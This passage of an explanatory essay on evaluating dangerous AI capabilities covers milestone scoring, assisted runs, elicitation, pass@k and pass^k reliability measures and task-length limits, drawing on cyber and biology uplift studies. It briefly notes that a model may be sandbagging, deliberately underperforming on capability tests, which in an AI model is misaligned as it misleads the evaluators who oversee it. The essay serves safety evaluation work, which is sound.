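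A bottleneck in this sense is a stage that is expensive for people, though a model may do it easily. Evaluators need to know both how expensive each stage is for people and how well the model does it. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with 6%. Avoiding detection matters mainly when attackers install software on a victim's machine and then control it remotely. Those two stages made up about 10% of the estimated cost of an attack, so even perfect help with them would leave most of the cost in place.

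The model may have had skills that its low scores don't show. It could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and it often made small syntax errors, which lowered its scores most in challenges with many steps. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at avoiding detection partly because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. If so, its scores differed between skills partly because some tests required more reliability than others.

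According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, every severe cyber incident the company analysed had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI tests each skill with a separate benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency.

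When a model must pass every test, a strong skill can't make up for a weak one, as it can in an average. But the result depends heavily on small differences in the weakest skill. On the consistency benchmark, the two models scored 90% and 87%. With three runs on each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance.

Publishing the stage scores separately also helps. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a profile of each model that covers its hazardous knowledge, its resistance to misuse, and how usable its harmful answers are. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, which a single combined score would have hidden.

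### Scoring the stages and predicting the whole

To score a late stage alone, an evaluator has to start the model partway through the task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a technique called the milestone method. They divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates:

*P*(task) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × *P*(stage *n*, given stage *n* − 1).

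Each stage succeeds more often than the whole task, so the evaluator needs fewer runs for a given precision. However, the formula assumes the agent has to complete the milestones in a fixed order.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten coding, logic and mathematics tasks. They compared the predicted success rate with the actual rate in 100 full runs per task. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the prediction was badly wrong for just one task. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, the method consistently underestimated the agents, because they had found other routes to the answer. The actual rate then fell outside the predicted range on seven of the ten tasks.

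This error is dangerous for safety purposes because it underestimates what a model can do. It is also likely to be worse on real tasks, since Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, and a real attacker who can't get past one stage may be able to go around it. Evaluators should therefore run the whole task even when the product of the stage scores is tiny.

A model may also fail every test at every stage. When Phuong and colleagues gave two early Gemini models ten unguided tries at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", neither model succeeded once. The researchers estimated from these results that the chance of success in one complete run was below one in 2,700. But a determined actor would make many attempts, and the risk then depends on how much progress is lost with each failure.

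Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how much. Let *p* be the chance of passing each milestone, *k* the number of milestones, and *B* the number of attempts, where trying one milestone once counts as one attempt. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is approximately

- *B* *p*^*k* if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and
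- (*B* *p*)^*k* / *k*! if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

They then applied exact versions of these calculations to the 40 failures. If each failure means starting again, they can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts. If the agent can save its progress, they can make that claim from the same failures for only ten attempts. Many digital tasks let people save their progress, so an evaluator who assumes that every failure means starting again may greatly overstate the safety the failures demonstrate.

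The product of the stage scores can also be too high, because a model that starts each stage afresh doesn't have to remember hours of earlier work or recover from its own mistakes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to detect this. In one task, an agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that gave inexact measurements of their heights. In another, it only had to estimate the height of a block. The researchers used its estimation errors to predict how well it would build if it fully used that skill, then compared the prediction with the towers it built.

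The same comparison can reveal a gate that isn't tied to any one stage. If a model scores 90% on each of five stages, multiplying the scores gives an expected completion rate of 59% for the whole task. If the model completes 20%, the evaluator should suspect something that matters only over a whole run, such as limited context or a tendency to lose track. In the assisted run, the evaluator should then supply a resource, such as a larger budget or a summary of the work so far.

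Recent cyber tests show signs of such a gate. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security company Irregular reports that OpenAI's model solved all 22 medium and hard single-objective tasks at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular also found that performance fell when a task required sustained, coherent work. The single-objective tasks were not stages of the scenarios, so their scores can't be multiplied to predict the scenario results.

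### Supplying the blocking stage

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini contains a clear example of assisted runs. The model had to explore a simulated network like that of a small online shop, gain administrator access, run its own commands on the web server and take data from cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the goal and access to the first machine. In the second, it also received a rough plan, and in the third, it received partial code for solving the scenario.

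No model succeeded unaided or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini both succeeded fairly reliably with the code. OpenAI also recorded how far each model got. Unaided, the models made little progress. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further, but they got stuck when they had to run their own commands on the web server. The code got them past that point. Their two obstacles therefore seem to have been finding a route through the network and breaking into the server.

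These results have limits. Thirty failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of almost 10%. Partial code is also an imprecise form of help, because it may assist with several stages at once. Older models struggled even with the code, partly because they did not always read it properly. So a model may fail an assisted run because it uses the help badly, even if it has the skills for the rest of the task.

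Giving a model more precise help shows more clearly which step is blocking it. CVE-Bench, the consistency benchmark that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, tests whether models can break into web applications. Evaluators can give the model only a general goal, or they can also describe the vulnerability. Running both versions would separate skill at finding a vulnerability from skill at exploiting it, but OpenAI ran only the version without the description.

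Evaluators can check for excessive help by also supplying a stage the model already does well. In the five-stage example, supplying stage 1 should raise success only from 3.3% to 3.6%. If success rises much more, the help probably contains information about other stages.

A starting point prepared by an expert may also be tidier than anything the model would produce. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their calculations depend on prepared starting points being at least as favourable as the ones an agent would reach itself, and that stage tests do not check this. One remedy is to save states that the model has reached. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this to collect training examples for computer-using agents. Whenever an agent passes a milestone, the system saves a copy of the workspace and the agent's record of completed work, useful findings and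 remaining goals.

An evaluator could use the same technique to test what comes after a blocking stage. At a 5% success rate, 200 tries at stage 3 would produce about ten successes, and the evaluator could start the model at stage 4 from each of them. This takes more resources than writing one ideal solution, but it shows whether the model can continue from its own imperfect work.

### Whether assisted runs overstate the danger

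One objection to assisted runs is that real users don't have the help. The person who wrote OpenAI's solver code knew how the scenario worked, unlike an attacker facing an unfamiliar network. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations because neither could solve the scenarios without the code.

That was a reasonable conclusion about what those models could do at the time. An evaluator who reported the assisted success rate as the chance of a successful attack would be badly wrong. But the assisted rate shows how much capability would become usable if the obstacle disappeared, which the unaided rate does not measure.

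The weight an assisted result deserves depends on who could supply the missing stage. If a skilled accomplice or a widely available tool could do it, some actors can already use the capability. If only a better model could, the result is a warning about future releases. If the help is knowledge that nobody outside the test would have, such as the location of a planted flaw, the result is less relevant to real attacks. Evaluators should describe the help in enough detail for readers to judge which case applies.

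Later results give some support to treating assisted success as a warning. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped running the scenarios with solver code because they had become too easy with that help, and GPT-5-thinking-mini had become the first model to solve the online shop scenario with only a rough plan. In February 2026, ten months after the o3 results, GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's threshold for operations on simulated networks. These results come from one company's series of models, and OpenAI changed its set of scenarios along the way, so they can't show how often such warnings prove correct.

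Phuong and colleagues tried to answer the objection by measuring the help. At each step, their model generated several possible actions, ranked by the probability the model assigned them. An expert went down the list and picked the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Choosing the action in position *i* counted as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. They then converted the total bits into an estimate of how often the model would succeed alone, equal to the product of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) over all the steps.

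The formula is seriously flawed because a step contributes a factor of only 1/2 even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion. A model that needed no corrections in ten steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method, its estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to actual success rates. Evaluators can still record the expert's choices to see where the model needed help, but they shouldn't use this formula to convert that record into a probability.

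Giving participants help can also make AI look less useful than it is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices working with and without AI. For one virology design task, the researchers gave the novices the published paper that documented the underlying method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measurable benefit of AI, because AI could have helped the novices find the right paper. Evaluators should check that any help they plan to give isn't part of what they want to measure.

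### Other ways to bring out hidden skill

Assisted runs work best when the evaluator suspects a particular obstacle. Elicitation can uncover skill even without such a suspicion, but either method can give misleading results.

Repeated attempts reveal skills that a model is too unreliable to show in a single run. In the five-stage example, a model with a 3.3% success rate has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. That figure overstates the danger if a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials.

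A larger budget for each attempt can matter more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that no model tested could finish it until given a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it is especially likely to hide skills needed for long attacks. It is also a mistake to report success on a budget that the chosen actor could not afford.

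Differences in how long models work can be misleading too. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that the larger model's runs were typically shorter. An evaluator who tested only the larger model would have underestimated what the GPT-5 family could do.

Because results also depend on the scaffold, METR (2024) advised evaluators to test several versions of the model and scaffold and use the best, or to justify testing only some of them. But picking the best result biases the score upward. If five scaffolds each had a true success rate of 50%, the highest of their scores on a 20-task test would average about 63%, assuming their results were independent. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. They should also check whether the scaffold's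 instructions contain expert knowledge about the test, because some of the measured skill would then come from the person who wrote them.

Many models refuse dangerous requests, which can hide skill completely. In tests of GPT-5-thinking by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the ordinary version refused every prompt in the agent tasks, while a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses, did substantially better than experienced people. But on a separate test of knowledge about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored 43% and the ordinary one 54%. Removing refusals doesn't always produce the strongest version of a model, so it is worth testing both.

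In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This prevents refusals from making a model look safe, but a model that refuses questions it couldn't have answered will seem more capable than it is.

Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) can bring out skills that prompting doesn't. It may also be needed if a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. After testing GPT-5-thinking, METR suggested that evaluators might need to use fine-tuning to elicit skills more strongly as models approach dangerous levels of capability.

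Training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. To tell which happened, evaluators can train the model on the format of the task while leaving out its dangerous content. They can also give the same training to an older model that appears to lack the skill. If the older model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill to both. Even then, the result matters if an actor could do the same fine-tuning.

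### When the limit lies outside the model

Sometimes the model does its part well and the person using it still can't finish the task. Biology offers the best evidence so far. The virus-protocol study that CSIS reports found that people using AI had 4.7 times the odds of success of the internet group, but only in the written stage. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

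*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS also cites. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

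Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. But the trial was likely to miss a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining data from all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it can't rule out a useful one.

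The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

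The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants never had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join all the stages into one process, and the researchers supplied some of the materials for later tasks. In effect, both groups received an assisted run, and about 94% of people still didn't complete the core tasks.

Limited hands-on skill was probably one of several obstacles. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. But the models also made mistakes. In the DNA task, their answers frequently included the wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

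A future trial could separate these explanations by adding a third group that receives correct, expert-written instructions. If that group also failed, the obstacle would be practical skill, and written advice from a better model would probably make little difference. If it did much better than the AI group, the obstacle would be the quality of the models' advice, and newer models could change the result even if participants' laboratory skills stayed the same.

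## Measuring reliability across repeated attempts

Unreliability is the easiest gating variable to measure, because an evaluator only has to run the same task several times. The usual headline score, an average success rate, doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. If model A always solves 60% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task 60% of the time, both average 60%.

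Two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

The evaluator then averages each measure over all the tasks.

| | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
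|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 97% | 13% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

Unreliability limits only model B, which can already do every task and would score 100% if it were perfectly consistent. Model A is already perfectly consistent, so to improve, it has to learn something new or have some other limit relaxed, such as a limit on context.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

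An evaluator never sees *p*, only the number of successes *c* in *n* runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard solution, which is to look at every possible group of *k* runs among the *n*. Pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

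where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

If a model succeeds in four of six runs, the six runs contain 15 possible groups of four. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 7%. Only two runs failed, so every group contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 20% for pass^4. Averaged over many tasks, that method gives estimates that are too high, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

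Applying the formulas to the average score for the whole test can also give the wrong answer. For model A, it gives a pass^4 of 13%, when the true figure is 60%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that hidden differences, such as some tasks being harder than others, always make pass^k higher than this estimate and pass@k lower. The size of the error is therefore a quick test of which model an agent resembles. For pass^4, the error is 47 percentage points for model A and zero for model B.

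If a model fails every run, its estimated pass@*k* is zero for any *k* up to the number of runs, but six straight failures are still consistent with a success rate of almost 40%.

A single run per task can't distinguish model A from model B, and the average score it gives is noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on 500 real programming problems. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences grew into different strategies.

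### Where current agents fall between A and B

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. The table compares their results with those of two agents from the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. The figures in brackets show what each agent would have scored if its chance of success had been the same on every task, as model B's is.

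| Agent | *k* | Average | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on computer work | 10 | 58% | 78% (over 99.9%) | 36% (0.4%) |
| Devstral-2 on programming | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% (99.4%) | 49.1% (10.3%) |
| DeepSWE-preview on programming | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% (87.9%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |

All three fall between the two models. The GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on 36% of tasks, failed every time on 22% and had mixed results on the other 42%.

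METR found a similar split on longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

These groups are rough because METR normally runs each task only six times. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs, and one that solves it 10% of the time has the same chance of failing all six. The agent could probably have solved some of the tasks in the "always failed" group if it had been given more attempts.

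Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

This surplus can arise even if runs are independent, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model may solve one two-hour task nearly every time and another almost never. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) checked whether runs that METR launched at about the same time agreed more often than runs launched separately. It found no sign of this, although the check would probably have missed a small effect.

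Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of how much shorter tasks must be if an agent has to succeed four times out of four. Agents had a 50% chance of doing so on tasks 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% time horizon. The two lengths would be equal for an agent like model A. For one like model B, the length for four successes would be roughly five times shorter, given how gradually success usually falls with task length in METR's data. Real agents are about midway between the two models on this measure also.

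### How much skill better consistency could release

The gap between an agent's average success rate and its pass@k is roughly how much the average would rise if the agent always did what it can do sometimes. For the GPT-5 agent on computer work, the gap is 20 points. For METR's GPT-5 agent, it is about 17 points, assuming the mixed tasks averaged 50%. Closing that gap would raise the agent's success rate on tasks near its horizon from 50% to 67%. Over all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, the same assumption gives a gap of only 8 or 9 points, because many of the tasks were far too easy or far too hard for the model attempting them.

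So better consistency could unlock a useful amount of skill, but far less than the 40 points available to model B. If an agent has failed a task in every run, an evaluator needs the assisted runs from the previous section to find out whether another gate is hiding a skill.

The gap is an imperfect guide because it grows with the number of attempts and, on tasks with few possible answers, includes lucky guesses. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and doesn't predict or bound that model's performance after more training.

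Some of the variation may come from vague test instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the scoring software would check, GPT-5's average rose from 58% to 68% and its pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Some of its earlier failures had therefore come from reasonable readings of a vague request. Evaluators should clarify their instructions before they blame a model for inconsistency, though a model that has to work from vague requests in practice will still face the problem.

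Setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness was less effective. It made two of three smaller open models more reliable and the third less reliable. All three still had a pass^3 well below their average.

### The Princeton reliability studies

A group at Princeton University around Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan has studied reliability in a broader sense. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures between them:

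- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it is right.
- Safety is whether it keeps to the rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

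Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1.

The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the group defined reliability, because they designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. One measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 1 and model B about 0.04. A model that failed every run of every task would also score 1. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome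 consistency of 0.80, which is higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents.

An agent can therefore become much more useful without becoming more reliable in this sense. The pass^k metric is better for deciding whether a gate has opened, because it rises when an agent turns consistent failures into consistent successes. The Princeton scores are more useful for judging whether a company could plan around an agent's failures. A company can send certain kinds of refund request to a person if the agent always fails at them, but it can't plan this way if the agent approves a request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two.

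The agent with the lowest outcome consistency scored 0.55 and had an accuracy of 50%. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance on every task, like model B, would score about 0.2, so even the lowest-scoring agent was much more consistent than model B. An early version of the work reported scores as low as 0.30, but its formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

Most agents coped well when tools failed, but rewording a request could reduce their accuracy by up to 24%. They were also poor at judging their own work. An agent was more confident about a task it had completed than one it had failed only 54% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so users can't rely on an agent's confidence to pick out its successful attempts.

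### Easy questions that models must get right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of a question that differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models.

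The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

That requirement means succeeding on all 16 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would meet it only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the failures are concentrated in a few questions. The five best models succeeded on all four attempts at a single question 94% to 98% of the time (pass^4).

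The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is very close to model A on this test. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it only sometimes got wrong.

Kelly and colleagues compare the 86% with a ceiling of 100%, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. This ceiling overstates how much skill is hidden by inconsistency, because a model that always failed one version of a question could still reach it. Pass@4 on single questions is a fairer ceiling. For the five best models, it is only 0.1 to 1.4 points above their single-try score.

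A small improvement in the success rate on a single try can make a large difference when a use requires many successes in a row. Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on a single try rose from 86% to 93%, while the score for 16 successes in a row rose from 50% to 74%. About two points of that 24-point rise came from the newer model refusing fewer questions.

Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the 16-success requirement on 35% of families at low reasoning effort and on 68% at its highest setting. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures, where models often misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

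Repeating one wording is not enough to measure reliability. In most families where any of the 12 best models failed, the model had trouble with just one of the four versions. An evaluator who happened to test only that version would conclude that the model lacked a skill it showed on the other three.

The scores probably understate how reliable these models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The questions also need only one reply and no tools, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable agents are when they work for hours and errors can compound within a task.

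### How much reliability a use requires

The success rate at which a skill becomes usable depends on what a failure costs and whether anyone would catch it in time. Suppose a success is worth *V*, an unnoticed failure costs *L*, and a check catches a fraction *d* of failures before they do harm. If attempts and checks cost almost nothing, using the model pays when

*p* > (1 − *d*)*L* / (*V* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

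The table gives the success rate that this requires.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | No check | Check catches 90% of failures | Check catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of a success | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times the value | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 times the value | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A good check can therefore make a mediocre model usable, which is one reason coding assistants spread early. Programmers read and test the suggestions, so a wrong one usually wastes a few minutes of their time. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such use, where a person reviews the output, from automation, where it takes effect directly. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

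In *New Paper*, an essay on their results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. This range is their judgement rather than a measurement, and the table shows how much it would change with a better check. Driverless cars, for example, need high accuracy because nobody can undo a crash.

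They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such levels. They admit that a straight-line extension of the recent trend reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. If they are right, skills that need very high reliability will take longer to become usable than the straight line suggests.

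Very high reliability is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At very high reliability, a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate, which is part of why METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability.

### Why unreliability may not hold back misuse

A model that is too unreliable to sell as an autonomous worker can still be reliable enough for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success. Anyone in that position needs only one good attempt, so pass@k measures the capability they can use. With model B, four attempts would give them a 97% chance of success on any task in the test, while a business that needed four successes in a row would get them only 13% of the time.

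An attacker searching for flaws in software can install a copy of the program, run the model against it many times and check whether any attack works. Failed attempts use computing time but alert nobody. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average.

Other kinds of misuse are less forgiving, since a failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders. Someone following instructions for a biological procedure may not discover a mistake for weeks, or may take a failure for a success. In each case, a failure can end the search. If it does so with probability *x*, and the person otherwise keeps trying, their chance of eventually succeeding is

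*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*).

| Success rate per attempt | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1% | *x* = 20% | *x* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 21% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 60% |

*x* is zero for a person who never mistakes a failure for a success and is never detected. Even a very unreliable model is enough for that person, who only has to make more attempts. At *x* = 20%, unreliability is a real gate. A model with a 5% success rate is then a poor tool, and raising that rate to 60% would make a large difference.

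These figures assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. On tasks where a model resembles model A, retrying the same request does not help. Retries can also help less than pass@k suggests. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent only that it had failed and allowed up to five retries, its success rate rose from 58% to 65%, well below its pass@10 of 78%. With feedback about what had gone wrong, the rate reached 73%. A person who understands the task well enough to explain the failure will get more from the same model than one who can only see that it failed.

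A persistent user can reword a failed request instead of repeating it. Models often fail one version of a question but answer a close variant correctly, so rewording may succeed where identical retries would not. An evaluator who wants to know what such a user could achieve should vary the wording between attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unreliability may help explain why agents have had only gradual effects on the economy despite their high benchmark scores. If so, slow adoption by businesses is weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse, because many businesses need it to work every time, while some attackers need it to work only once.

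## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

Task length can gate a skill because a longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. Evaluators can measure this limit by counting the steps a model completes before an error, which is precise but suits only artificial tasks. They can also find out how long people need for the tasks a model can finish. This method suits realistic work but gives very rough figures for the strongest models.

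### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *H* steps is then *p*^*H*. To find the number of steps it finishes with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy *p* | Steps finished half the time (*s* = 0.5) | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
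|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps to the length of task a model can finish half the time. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624, although the gain in accuracy is less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing exponentially. To go from 100 steps to 200, a model only has to improve its step accuracy from 99.31% to 99.65%, which most tests would miss.

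The formula assumes that step accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If a model with 99% step accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the length of task it can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. A model that learns to check its work can therefore finish much longer tasks without getting any better at the individual steps.

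### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep going on a task made up of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task needed and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to keep carrying out the plan.

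The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half, so its accuracy over those 15 turns must have averaged about 95% or lower.

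Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, contrary to the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. This was partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even where both were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have missed most of the difference between them.

Models that reason before answering did far better. In a version where the model had to process many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 over 2,100. To complete 2,100 steps at least half the time, a model must average no more than about one uncorrected error per 3,000 steps.

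The experiment bears on a dispute about whether reasoning models really reason. Some researchers had taken the models' failures on longer versions of simple puzzles as a sign that they don't. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently knew the right procedure, because they followed it correctly for many steps before making a mistake. On this account, the models had the skill, and task length was the gating variable.

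The running sum supports that reading for simple, repetitive work. It is weaker evidence about long projects, where a model also has to plan the work and may do it badly. The step counts don't carry over to agents either, because an agent that can run code could avoid this limit by adding up thousands of numbers with a short program.

### How METR builds a time horizon

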